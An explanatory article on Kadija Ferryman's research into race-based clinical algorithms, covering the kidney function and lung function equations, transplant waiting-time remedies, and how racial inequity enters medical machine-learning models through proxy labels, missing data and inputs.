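# Kadija Ferryman on race-based clinical algorithms and the use of race in medical AI

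## How race came to be used in clinical equations

Kadija Ferryman is an anthropologist who studies race, ethics and policy in health technology. She is an assistant professor of health policy and management at Johns Hopkins University and a core faculty member of its Berman Institute of Bioethics. According to *Kadija Ferryman*, a profile by the research institute Data & Society, where she did her postdoctoral work, she has a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Yale and a doctorate in anthropology from the New School for Social Research. Her doctoral research dealt with the ethics of using genomics in diagnosis. While interviewing physicians, geneticists and IT workers for it, she grew skeptical that large collections of electronic health records would fix medicine's neglect of minority patients, according to Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI's Biases*. Her research now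 covers genomics, medical records, artificial intelligence, and the older and much simpler practice of using a formula to change a patient's test result according to race.

A clinical algorithm is any rule, score or equation that guides a medical decision. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, apply the term to both simple flowcharts and AI models. Race correction, also called race adjustment or race norming, means changing the algorithm's result according to the patient's recorded race, often by a fixed multiplier. Developers can also write race-specific equations, with a separate formula for each racial group derived from measurements of that group. A race-free (or race-neutral) equation gives the same result whatever the patient's race, but it can still be more accurate for one group than for another.

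Ferryman and her co-authors start from the view that race is a social category. Societies sort people into races, a process called racialization, and the categories then affect where people live, what work they do and how doctors treat them. This view is compatible with average test results differing between groups. Dorothy Roberts, a professor of law and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, called race "a political category that does have staggering biological consequences" at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Examining the History, Consequences, and Effects of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2023). At the same workshop, Jennifer Tsai, an emergency physician, pointed out that genetic differences are larger within racial groups than between them, and that the US census has changed its racial categories at every count since 1790. If race is a social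 category, recorded race in an equation is a proxy, a variable that stands in for something nobody measured directly and that is difficult to identify.

### The kidney equations

Equations for kidney function illustrate the problem. The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, in milliliters per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square meters. Measuring it directly means tracking how fast the body clears a marker substance, which is too cumbersome for routine care. Laboratories therefore report an estimate, the eGFR, calculated mainly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys slow down. But creatinine levels also depend on how much the body makes, which depends chiefly on muscle mass. The equations use age and sex as rough stand-ins for muscle mass, and for years they also used race.

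In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the equation that became the US standard:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The equation has separate "min" and "max" terms because eGFR falls more gently with creatinine at low levels than at high ones. The "min" term affects the result only when creatinine is below κ, and the "max" term only when it is above κ. The last factor makes a Black patient's result 15.9 percent higher than that of a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine. The earlier MDRD Study equation had a larger factor, about 1.21.

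The group derived the 1.159 factor by regression on data from 8,254 people. Black participants had higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR, and the factor made the equation fit both groups. The usual explanation was that Black Americans have more muscle. Horsfall and colleagues call this a conjecture, and Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite analyses that cast doubt on it. The statistical difference is better supported than this explanation. Hsu and colleagues, whose results appear in the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that leaving race out of creatinine equations made them less accurate, even after allowing for several other influences on creatinine.

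In 2021 the CKD-EPI group went back to the same data and fitted the equation again without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories adopt the new equation immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the task force had spent ten months comparing the alternatives. Its criteria included accuracy against measured GFR, the diversity of the people whose data were used to develop each equation and the consequences for care.

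For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, which is four times κ, only the second of the two creatinine terms affects the result. The 2009 equation gives 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55, or 141 × 0.1871 × 0.6795, which is 17.9. If his record lists him as Black, the multiplier raises this to 20.8. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.1895 × 0.7103, or 19.1, whatever his race.

In the United States, a patient who has not started dialysis begins to accrue waiting time for a donor kidney when GFR is 20 or lower. Under the 2009 equation, this man could start accruing time on the same blood sample if he was white but not if he was Black. Solving the equations in reverse shows how much sicker he had to become to qualify if he was Black.

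| Equation and recorded race | eGFR at creatinine 3.6 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 17.9 | 3.29 |
| 2009, Black | 20.8 | 3.72 |
| 2021, any race | 19.1 | 3.47 |

The new equation gives a result between the old equation's results for Black and non-Black patients, so Black patients qualify earlier than before and everyone else slightly later. It also removes the need to choose a race for biracial patients. Tsai observed that this choice could decide whether a biracial person's eGFR qualified for the waiting list, and Vyas and colleagues found no guidance on what a doctor should do for a patient with a white mother and a Black father.

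### What the 2021 equation gained and lost

The CKD-EPI group tested both equations on 4,050 people with measured GFR, 579 of them Black. In Black participants, the 2009 equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7, and the 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6. In the other participants, the median overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9.

Another measure of accuracy is the share of estimates that fall within 30 percent of the measured value. With the 2021 equation, that share rose from 85.1 to 87.2 percent in Black participants and fell from 89.5 to 86.5 percent in the others, which left the two groups nearly level. Yet the gap between the groups in median error more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.6. People who want estimates to be usable equally often in both groups will prefer the 2021 equation, while those who want them to miss by the same amount in the same direction will prefer the 2009 one.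 The 2009 equation's overestimate in Black participants is also uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, though the gap between groups remained.

Overestimating kidney function can hide kidney disease and delay a transplant. Underestimating it brings earlier diagnosis, but can also lead doctors to diagnose disease that is not there or to withhold drugs that are unsafe for failing kidneys. In the group's projections for US adults, the switch raised the prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Black people from 14.3 to 16.3 percent and lowered it among others from 11.7 to 10.3 percent.

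Before 2021, some hospitals kept the 2009 equation but deleted its race multiplier. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped race-based reporting in 2017 after medical students, including Darshali Vyas, pressed for the change. Deletion alone was the least accurate option for Black patients, with a median underestimate of 7.1. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gave the best results. A race-free equation that used both markers gave estimates that were 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for others, and more than 90 percent of estimates in each group were within 30 percent of the measured value. Cystatin C provided much of the correction that race had been used for, but few laboratories routinely offered the test in 2021.

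### Restoring lost waiting time

Adopting a new equation did not correct waiting times already based on the old one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, prohibited race-inclusive calculations from July 27, 2022. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* then allowed Black candidates registered before that date to receive the waiting time that a race-free calculation would have given them. Hospitals had to search old medical records for the evidence. In the policy's first six months, to July 5, 2023, 506 candidates with restored time received a kidney, according to UNOS, the nonprofit that managed the list.

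Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a fuller account in March 2026. According to HealthDay's *Wait-time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026), their quasi-experimental analysis compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy took effect in January 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), more than 21,000 Black candidates had gained time, with a median of 1.7 years. That is a large credit when the average wait is three to five years. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. By June 2025, 7,484 of the candidates with restored time had received a kidney. Some of them would have received one anyway, so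 the change in the rate is a better measure of the policy's effect than that total.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, which surprised Khazanchi. A separate analysis by a researcher named Schold, which CU Anschutz described, put the share of listings at 32 percent. Some patients had no earlier test to find because their disease wasn't diagnosed until their kidneys failed. Khazanchi also suspects that some transplant centers had more staff than others to search records from other hospitals. Changing an equation does not help patients who never see a kidney specialist. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, said in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the policy had repaid a historical debt and that the remaining obstacle was getting onto the list at all.

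### Beyond the kidney

The kidney equation was one of many clinical tools that adjusted for race. Vyas and colleagues compiled a partial list of thirteen, from cardiology and obstetrics to cancer care. One was the American Heart Association's score for the risk of death in patients admitted with heart failure, which added three points for any patient identified as "nonblack". The association gave no rationale for this. The adjustment gave Black patients lower risk scores, and since doctors were advised to use the score in deciding on referrals and resources, it could direct care away from them. A calculator for heart surgery instead raised the estimated risk of death for Black patients, which might steer them away from an operation. Either a higher or a lower estimate can do harm, depending on the decision it informs. For most of the tools, Vyas and colleagues inferred the harm from how doctors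 were likely to use the result and did not measure it. They proposed that doctors ask whether the evidence for a correction is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism supports it, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. The 2009 kidney equation does reasonably well on the first question and badly on the other two.

Specialty societies began removing race from their tools fairly quickly after that. Obstetricians replaced a calculator that gave Black and Hispanic women lower odds of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. The 2021 version uses chronic hypertension in place of race, and Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, report that hypertension explained the difference in risk. They also describe the American Academy of Pediatrics' decision to remove race from all its clinical algorithms and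 guidelines. Lung specialists endorsed race-free equations in 2023, though that change was more disputed.

Change in hospitals was uneven. OPTN could order transplant programs to change, but the kidney societies could only recommend it, and Vyas told the National Academies workshop that most laboratories still used race in eGFR despite the recommendation. New York City's health department tried to close this kind of gap between recommendation and practice through its Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms, launched in 2021. Member hospital systems pledged to end race adjustment in at least one of three calculations (kidney function, lung function and vaginal birth after cesarean), so a hospital could keep the pledge and still use race in the other two.

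Support for removing race from clinical equations across the board has also weakened somewhat. Horsfall and colleagues cite a 2024 federal review that found the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context, and an expert panel that warned against removing it before checking the effect on accuracy and fairness. In August 2026, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an article for clinicians, reported that several specialties were still re-examining the use of race.

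The kidney equations fall within the subject Ferryman studies, but she had no part in developing them. The race correction she has analyzed at length is the one used in lung function tests. Doctors were adjusting those tests for race long before anyone estimated a GFR.

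## Should lung function tests use race?

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how quickly. The patient breathes in fully, then exhales as hard as possible into a mouthpiece. The total volume exhaled is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second is the FEV1. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests obstructed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

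The raw volumes are hard to interpret, because tall people have bigger lungs and everyone's capacity falls with age. A reference equation therefore estimates what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would blow, and until recently most laboratories also entered race. The result is the percent predicted:

percent predicted = 100 × measured value ÷ expected value

Doctors usually treat 80 percent of the predicted value as the bottom of the normal range. Some guidelines instead use the lower limit of normal, the 5th percentile of the healthy reference group, so one in twenty healthy people falls below it by definition.

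Reddick (2023), in *Reconsidering the Use of Race in Spirometry Interpretation*, gives an example from the MESA Lung Study, a large cohort project. A 65-year-old man's FEV1 is 70 percent of the predicted value under the white equation, which indicates moderate lung disease, and 82 percent under the Black equation, which is normal. The percentages differ only because the equations predict different values. If his FEV1 were 2.1 liters, the predicted value would be 3.00 liters under the white equation and 2.56 under the Black one.

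On FEV1 alone, a veteran would qualify for a 30 percent disability rating from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) with the 70 percent reading and for no rating with the 82 percent reading. A younger man with the same percentages and a slightly low FEV1-to-FVC ratio would be fit for firefighting under the Black equation but not under the white one. So a low reading can bring treatment and compensation, but it can also disqualify someone from a job.

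### From correction factors to separate equations

John Hutchinson, the English physician who made the spirometer a credible instrument in the 1840s, grouped his subjects by occupation, while Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation physician, grouped his by race and claimed a 20 percent "deficiency" in Black people. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported lower average lung capacity in Black Union soldiers than in white ones. In the official American Thoracic Society (ATS) statement *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023) point out that Gould's account left out the poorer food, crowded camps and higher rates of tuberculosis among soldiers who had been enslaved. Black scholars objected at the time. James McCune Smith, the first African American physician, proposed climate as an explanation, and Kelly Miller later pointed to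 social conditions.

The modern correction factor dates from 1974, when Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill studied asbestos workers in Louisiana. Their factor of 1.132 put a healthy Black man's expected lung volumes about 12 percent below a white man's. Four years later, the federal cotton dust standard included a 15 percent adjustment to protect Black applicants, whom employers might otherwise have turned away for low readings. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) think the usual history of spirometry, which runs straight from Cartwright to the present, leaves out this difference between clinical and occupational uses.

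In a 1990 survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada, 53 percent applied no race correction. The ATS and its European counterpart began recommending race-specific equations in 2005, and in 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published a set for use worldwide. According to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, the data for that set came from 74,187 people, 77.4 percent of them in the category "Caucasian" and 4.8 percent in "African American".

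### The 2022 argument

Ferryman took up the question with three Johns Hopkins colleagues, the lung specialists J. Henry Brems and Meredith McCormack and the bioethicist Jeremy Sugarman. Their paper, *Ethical Considerations Regarding the Use of Race in Pulmonary Function Testing* (Brems et al., *CHEST*, 2022), begins with what accuracy means in this setting. Adding race may let an equation predict the lung volumes of healthy people more precisely, but that doesn't mean the equation is any better at distinguishing healthy lungs from diseased ones.

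Suppose a group of apparently healthy adults grew up beside a highway and have lungs a tenth smaller as a result. An equation fitted to that group will match their lung volumes very well, but it will also treat their reduced volumes as normal.

The next premise is that if race improves a prediction only because it stands in for other causes, doctors should use those causes instead. Lung researchers have proposed genetic ancestry and seated height as candidates, but Brems and his co-authors were cautious about both, with good reason. Seated height reflects trunk size better than standing height does, but childhood nutrition and illness also affect a person's proportions, so using it could put the effects of deprivation back into the definition of normal. Genetic ancestry can correlate with the same neighborhoods and exposures as race, and doctors may interpret it as race measured with a DNA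 test.

Finally, any gain in accuracy has to outweigh the harms of using race, which can be physical (a missed diagnosis), economic (a lost disability payment) or social (the belief that races have innately different lungs). But the authors also counted harms from leaving race out. A Black or Asian firefighter whose lungs are normal under a race-specific equation could lose eligibility for the job under a race-free one, with no change in health.

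Under these premises, anyone who wants to keep race has to justify it, and a small gain in fit would not be enough. But the article's support for removing race is conditional. Brems and colleagues listed safeguards for keeping race and a parallel set for eliminating it, so they treated both as choices that patients would need protection from. They proposed tests for judging a policy, and in 2022 much of the evidence needed to apply those tests was still coming in.

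### Race built into the device

The next year Ferryman and Brems wrote an editorial on an article by the philosophers Liao and Carbonell, who argue that medical devices can "materialize" oppression, meaning that a device's design can perpetuate a discriminatory pattern even when its users don't intend to discriminate. By then most laboratories had replaced correction factors with race-specific equations, which look more neutral. In *How Materialized Oppression Contributes to Bioethics* (2023), Ferryman and Brems argue that these equations "directly descend" from the correction factors and keep the assumption of an essential biological difference between races.

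An equation's origins alone wouldn't show that it is wrong, and the cotton dust standard shows that the history is mixed. The stronger objection is that both methods treat the average lung volume of Black people as the healthy value for a Black patient, regardless of what made that average lower.

The editorial also borrows the concept of enactment from the philosophy of science and medicine. Annemarie Mol, who studied how hospitals deal with atherosclerosis, described how the disease can take different forms in the same person depending on how doctors identify and treat it. On this view, medical practices help produce the realities they measure. The 65-year-old man, for example, has moderate lung disease in one laboratory but not in another, and his treatment, records and benefits follow from the result. Ferryman and Brems want ethicists to start with the reference data, the earlier versions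 of a device and the design choices that led to the one on the market, rather than take the device as given and study its "implications".

Working this way, they had already found that two other lung tests, of total lung volume and of how well oxygen passes into the blood, rely on equations validated in white people, and that these had received much less attention than spirometry. Later data suggest that the choice of equation matters for lung volume too. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that when a laboratory serving a safety-net population replaced an older lung volume equation with GLI's, 34.2 percent of tests on Black patients moved from normal to abnormal, compared with 5.4 percent of tests on white patients. The figures do not show which equation was right.

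Conclusions about race in spirometry do not carry over easily to other devices, such as the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through or onto the skin. Its developers generally validated it in mostly white populations, and it is less accurate on darker skin. Following Liao and Carbonell, Ferryman and Brems note that the oximeter fails because its design does not deliberately account for race, whereas the spirometer's does. Skin pigment physically affects the oximeter's reading, while race in a spirometry equation is a social category that laboratories have used as if it were a property of lungs. A general rule of ignoring race would therefore not correct the oximeter's error.

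Ferryman and Brems also ask Liao and Carbonell to clarify what race means in these equations. Cartwright claimed that slavery strengthened Black people's "weak" lungs, so even he believed the trait could change. Chinese laboratories have corrected for differences between Han Chinese and other ethnic groups, and it is unclear whether the correction is for biology, living conditions or both.

### Does race improve the prediction?

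The MESA Lung Study tested the first premise directly. Researchers measured the lung function of 3,344 white, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults, with an average age of 65, and followed them for a median of 11.6 years. In that time there were 181 events related to chronic lung disease and 547 deaths. The researchers compared the equations by their C statistic, which is roughly the chance that, of two people, the one who later has the event had the lower lung function score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For lung disease events, the race-specific equations predicted almost as well as the race-free ones, with a C statistic 0.005 lower on FEV1 and 0.008 lower on FVC.

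R. Graham Barr, the study's senior author, objects to defining normal lungs from a single round of measurements. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Questions Widely Used Race-Based Formula to Define Lung Disease*, he points out that doctors set the thresholds for diabetes and high blood pressure by following people over time. In *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest*, Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found that including race did not improve models of breathlessness or of the lungs' appearance on CT scans. Another analysis compared Black adults whose FEV1 was normal by the Black standard but low by the white one with Black adults whose FEV1 was normal by the white standard. The first group had a 48 percent higher rate of breathlessness and almost twice the mortality.

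Results like these changed the ATS's position. Its 2021 workshop had ended without consensus. According to Undark's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024), participants worried about unintended consequences and harm to patients, and the group reached a decision only after five more studies, with some dissent. In 2023 the ATS recommended that laboratories use a race-free equation, GLI Global, for everyone. It comes from the same data as the 2012 equations, reweighted so that each of four racial groups counts equally.

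Bhakta and colleagues describe the equation as a "race composite" and warn that it can still build the effects of harmful exposures into normal values. They ask for research on jobs, insurance and other uses outside the clinic. But they also place the "burden of proof of benefit" on any continued use of race, which goes further than the 2022 article.

### Who would gain and who would lose

In 2024, James Diao and colleagues used data from 369,077 people to estimate the effects of a full switch from the 2012 equations to GLI Global in the United States. They projected that 12.5 million Americans could have their breathing impairment reclassified. The largest changes were in opposite directions for Black and white people.

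| Projected change under GLI Global | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low volumes without airway obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate-to-severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly VA disability payments | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

Another 72,000 people in the "Asian or other" group would be ineligible for firefighting, so the firefighter in the 2022 article was a realistic example. But the count includes many people who will never apply, since the country has only about a million firefighters. On the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants, Asian and Black candidates would have moved up an average of 21 places, shortening their wait by 4.3 days.

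The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well. Their C statistics can be similar despite such large shifts because the C statistic averages over every possible cutoff, while a fire department uses one or two. At the lower limit of normal, GLI Global caught more true cases and produced more false alarms among Black participants, and fewer of both among white participants. Diao's team could not say how many of the newly flagged people had undetected disease.

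### The case against the race-free equation

Adibi and Sadatsafavi make the most searching criticism. Removing race from an equation, they argue, doesn't remove assumptions about why groups differ. For any patient, GLI Global gives an expected value somewhere between the old Black value and the old white value. How far it moves toward the white value amounts to a guess about how much of the gap comes from harmful exposures:

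implied share = (GLI Global − Black value) ÷ (white value − Black value)

They used national survey data to calculate an implied share of 62 percent for Black adults. An earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others had attributed only 26.3 percent of the Black–white gap in FEV1 to social and environmental factors. If that estimate is right, GLI Global overcorrects, and some healthy Black patients will get abnormal results. Applying each share to the 65-year-old man, again supposing he blew 2.1 liters, illustrates how much the difference matters.

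| Share of the gap put down to exposures | Expected FEV1 (liters) | His percent predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (Black equation) | 2.56 | 82 |
| 26.3 percent (their estimate) | 2.68 | 78 |
| 62 percent (GLI Global) | 2.83 | 74 |
| All (white equation) | 3.00 | 70 |

Even by the critics' own estimate, he falls below 80. That estimate is uncertain because a survey can count only the exposures it recorded. The remaining 73.7 percent is unexplained, which does not mean it is genetic. The 62 percent describes how the equation behaves and is not evidence about lungs. Still, the criticism holds, because the GLI chose its weights to represent four groups equally rather than deriving them from the causes of the gap.

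Their second objection is to the evidence from outcomes. They built a deliberately bad equation that gave everyone the same expected FEV1, regardless of age, sex or height, and tested it on people with or at risk of lung disease. On a scale equivalent to the C statistic, it scored 0.787 for predicting death within ten years, against 0.640 for GLI Global and 0.604 for the race-specific equations. Nobody would use such an equation to diagnose disease, but it predicts death well because older people exhale less air and die sooner, so a score that ignores age partly reflects age. A race-free score may predict death partly in the same way, by reflecting race and everything that shortens Black lives. This weakens the case for GLI Global. It also weakens the use of equal C statistics, including MESA's, to show that race adds nothing to diagnosis.

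Comparing patients with their own earlier results is a somewhat better check. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* did this for people who took the test more than once at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. According to epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025), switching to the race-neutral equation moved 19.2 percent of Black patients from normal to abnormal. The FEV1 of these reclassified patients declined at a similar rate to that of patients whom both equations classed as abnormal, which is consistent with the old equation having missed real disease. The result may not apply to healthy job applicants, because these were hospital patients with repeat tests.

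The firefighter problem partly reflects a mathematical conflict between standards of fairness. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare two standards from research on algorithmic fairness. Under "independence", scores carry no information about race, so a cutoff excludes about the same share of each group. Race-specific percent predicted values meet that standard. Under "sufficiency", the same score implies the same prognosis whatever the patient's race, and the outcome studies suggest that race-free values come closer to this. A theorem shows that, except in special cases, no score can satisfy such standards all at once. Adibi and Sadatsafavi accept that sufficiency seems right for clinical care but doubt that it suits hiring or insurance, a concern much like the one raised in the *CHEST* article. A fire department could avoid part of the dilemma by testing whether applicants can do the work.

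### Adoption since 2023

Most specialists now support the change to race-free equations. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), which Ferryman coauthored, reports a survey of lung specialists from early 2024. Of the 66 who replied, 64 percent recommended race-free equations and 9 percent wanted only race-specific ones. Just over half worked with a laboratory that had switched to race-free equations. The sample was limited, since the response rate was 29 percent, nearly all respondents worked at academic centers, and only one was Black. Only 51 percent correctly answered two questions about how the choice of equation changes Black and white patients' results.

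In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, 40.0 percent preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28.2 percent preferred GLI Global. Respondents were also more comfortable with a medical calculator using race than using a postal code, which is a problem for anyone hoping to replace race with neighborhood deprivation. Many did not identify with the racial categories offered.

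The VA paused its transition to race-neutral equations after about 30 percent of its laboratories had switched. A difference of one percentage point in a veteran's test result can change their pension. Mass General Brigham, which has removed race from its own lung tests, describes a 2025 paper in which Rohan Khazanchi and co-authors call for a remedy for patients whose disability ratings may have been too low because of the old equations. Kidney patients received a similar remedy when their lost time on the transplant waiting list was restored.

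In one study, surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for a Black patient when they saw race-free lung function results. That could spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure. In an August 2026 ATS podcast hosted by Brems, lung specialists were still discussing how the new equations should affect the decision to operate.

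## How race enters machine learning through health data

In a lung function equation, race is a term in a published formula, so a laboratory can find it and remove it. A machine learning model is harder to inspect because nobody writes its formula by hand. Developers give the software thousands of past cases, each with inputs (age, diagnoses, test results) and a label, which is the outcome they want to predict. The software adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. If the inputs or labels reflect unequal treatment of Black and white patients, the model can reproduce that inequality even if race is not one of the inputs.

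### A label that stands for the wrong thing

The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It did not use race as an input. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but need is hard to express as one number, so they trained the algorithm to predict spending. *Framing Inequity in Health Technology* (Ferryman 2022) explains that health care institutions typically spend less on Black patients than on white patients, even when the Black patients are sicker. The algorithm therefore ranked some healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, calculated that fixing it would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

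Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000 a year, while the other costs $9,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will still rank the second patient as needier. Checking its predictions against actual spending would reveal no error, and adding more Black patients to the data wouldn't help. The developers would have to notice that spending is a bad proxy for need, which requires knowing something about how American health care works.

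### Care that never reached the record

Other labels are sound in principle but wrong for patients who received less care. If nobody tests a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the record contains no sepsis diagnosis and the model treats the patient as healthy. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data helps prevent AI from amplifying racial disparity* describes a simulation of this problem, in which researchers relabeled some ill patients as "untested and healthy". A model trained on the altered data did worse than random guessing at identifying who had sepsis. With the researchers' correction for the missing tests, it was right about 60 percent of the time, on par with a model trained on simulated data in which everyone had an equal chance of being tested. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors themselves,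 but a hospital working with its own records would not know which untested patients had sepsis.

Missing records can affect whole groups of patients. Ferryman notes that researchers often prefer complete records from people with long-term doctors, which leaves out those who move between providers. In a national health survey, Social Security numbers are missing more often for Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander respondents than for white ones, which makes them harder to link to death certificates. When analysts merge datasets, they may reclassify or drop mixed-race people to make the categories match. Missing data can also mislead doctors. Some Black patients were told that they carried a genetic marker for a heart condition, but researchers later found that earlier studies had misclassified the marker because they included too few Black people.

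### Inputs that carry race

Deleting the race column from a dataset does not remove race from the other columns. For example, anyone who has a patient's creatinine, age, sex and a kidney function estimate (eGFR) reported under the 2009 equation can recalculate the eGFR without the race multiplier. If the reported value is about 1.16 times the recalculated one, the laboratory recorded the patient as Black. If the two are equal, it didn't. A model trained on old laboratory records can learn the same relationship.

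Medical images also contain information about race, though nobody knows exactly where. In 2021, researchers including Judy Gichoya, a radiologist, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, reported that image models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans. The models could do this even from degraded images, and human experts could not match them. A diagnostic model may therefore use race to reach its answer even if its developers never supplied it, though the finding does not show that every model does.

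An input can also reflect racial inequality without revealing anyone's race. Ferryman discusses New Jersey's guidelines for rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, which relied partly on SOFA, an organ failure score. High creatinine worsens a patient's score, which lowers their priority. Harald Schmidt, Dorothy Roberts and Nwamaka Eneanya objected that kidney disease and high blood pressure are more common in Black Americans largely because of unequal conditions, and that the score therefore penalizes people for harm they have already suffered.

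This problem differs from the one with the spending algorithm. The creatinine reading may accurately show that the patient's kidneys are failing, so someone who wants ventilators to save as many lives as possible has a reason to keep creatinine in the score. Better data can't settle whether past injustice should change a patient's priority for a ventilator, because that is an ethical question.

### Representative data and unequal care

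Ferryman began studying these problems before hospitals were using much machine learning. For *Fairness in Precision Medicine* (2018), Ferryman and Pitcan interviewed 21 researchers, ethicists, technologists and patient advocates about precision medicine, which they defined as combining many kinds of data to learn about individuals' health. They found interviewees through professional networks, and only two were patient advocates. They warned that the interviews recorded perceptions of risk and did not identify actual harms. The study is most useful for explaining how particular kinds of data become misleading.

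Several interviewees pointed out that American medical records exist largely for billing. Jake Marcus, a software engineer, said that doctors disagree about how to define sepsis and that hospitals differ on when an admission begins, so the same label can describe different events. James Faghmous, a computer scientist, complained about analysts who lack "data empathy" and have little idea how or why their data was collected.

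Karriem Watson, who recruits minority patients for research, gave the most detailed example. At the time, guidelines recommended lung cancer screening for people aged 55 to 80 with a smoking history of 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. The rule came from a trial of about 53,000 people, only 4 percent of them African American. Watson said that many smokers in the communities he served did not qualify because they smoked less than a pack a day, often menthols, even though these communities had a heavier burden of lung cancer.

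Patients who don't qualify for screening have no screening results in their records, and doctors may find their cancers later. Ferryman thinks this probably helps explain why clinical data show Black patients arriving with more advanced lung cancer. A dataset could include Black patients in the right proportion and still contain this pattern. A model trained on it could correctly predict late-stage disease in Black patients without showing that an eligibility rule had contributed to it. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the thresholds to age 50 and 20 pack-years, but earlier records still reflect the old rule.

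Ferryman ran into the same confusion about representative data at an online conference, which she described in a February 2022 post for the University of Oslo. A speaker was presenting a machine learning tool for detecting prostate cancer. Ferryman, who has several relatives with the disease, asked how the developers had considered racial disparities, and the speaker replied that their dataset was representative. But Black men are less likely than white men to get a diagnostic MRI or treatment that follows the guidelines, and they wait longer between diagnosis and treatment. Ferryman notes that there is some research on biological differences, but also evidence that Black and white men who receive similar care have similar outcomes. A developer who sees only the worse outcomes could mistake the effects of poor care for a more aggressive disease.

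Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist at New York University, told Ferryman and Pitcan that Project Baseline, a study by Google's parent company Alphabet, could meet its target for African American participants by recruiting in Palo Alto, California, and still reveal little about African Americans elsewhere. The project's team replied that it was also recruiting in Los Angeles and North Carolina.

### Why "artifact" and not "bias"

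In the Oslo post, Ferryman argued that people should stop calling health datasets biased and treat them as "political artifacts" that reflect and shape how power is distributed in a society. She borrowed part of the argument from Kinjal Dave, who had written that talk of bias draws attention to individual technologists' intentions and away from the institutions they work for. "Bias" also suggests a defect that could be removed from the data, but the late-stage lung cancers in the records are real, and deleting or rebalancing them would hide what happened to those patients.

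The case for abandoning the word "bias" altogether is weaker. Statisticians use it to mean a systematic error, regardless of anyone's motives. The researchers who found the fault in the spending algorithm needed that concept to measure how far its scores departed from patients' actual health. Ferryman did not insist on the change, and her best-known article on the subject, published the following year, has "Biased Data" in its title.

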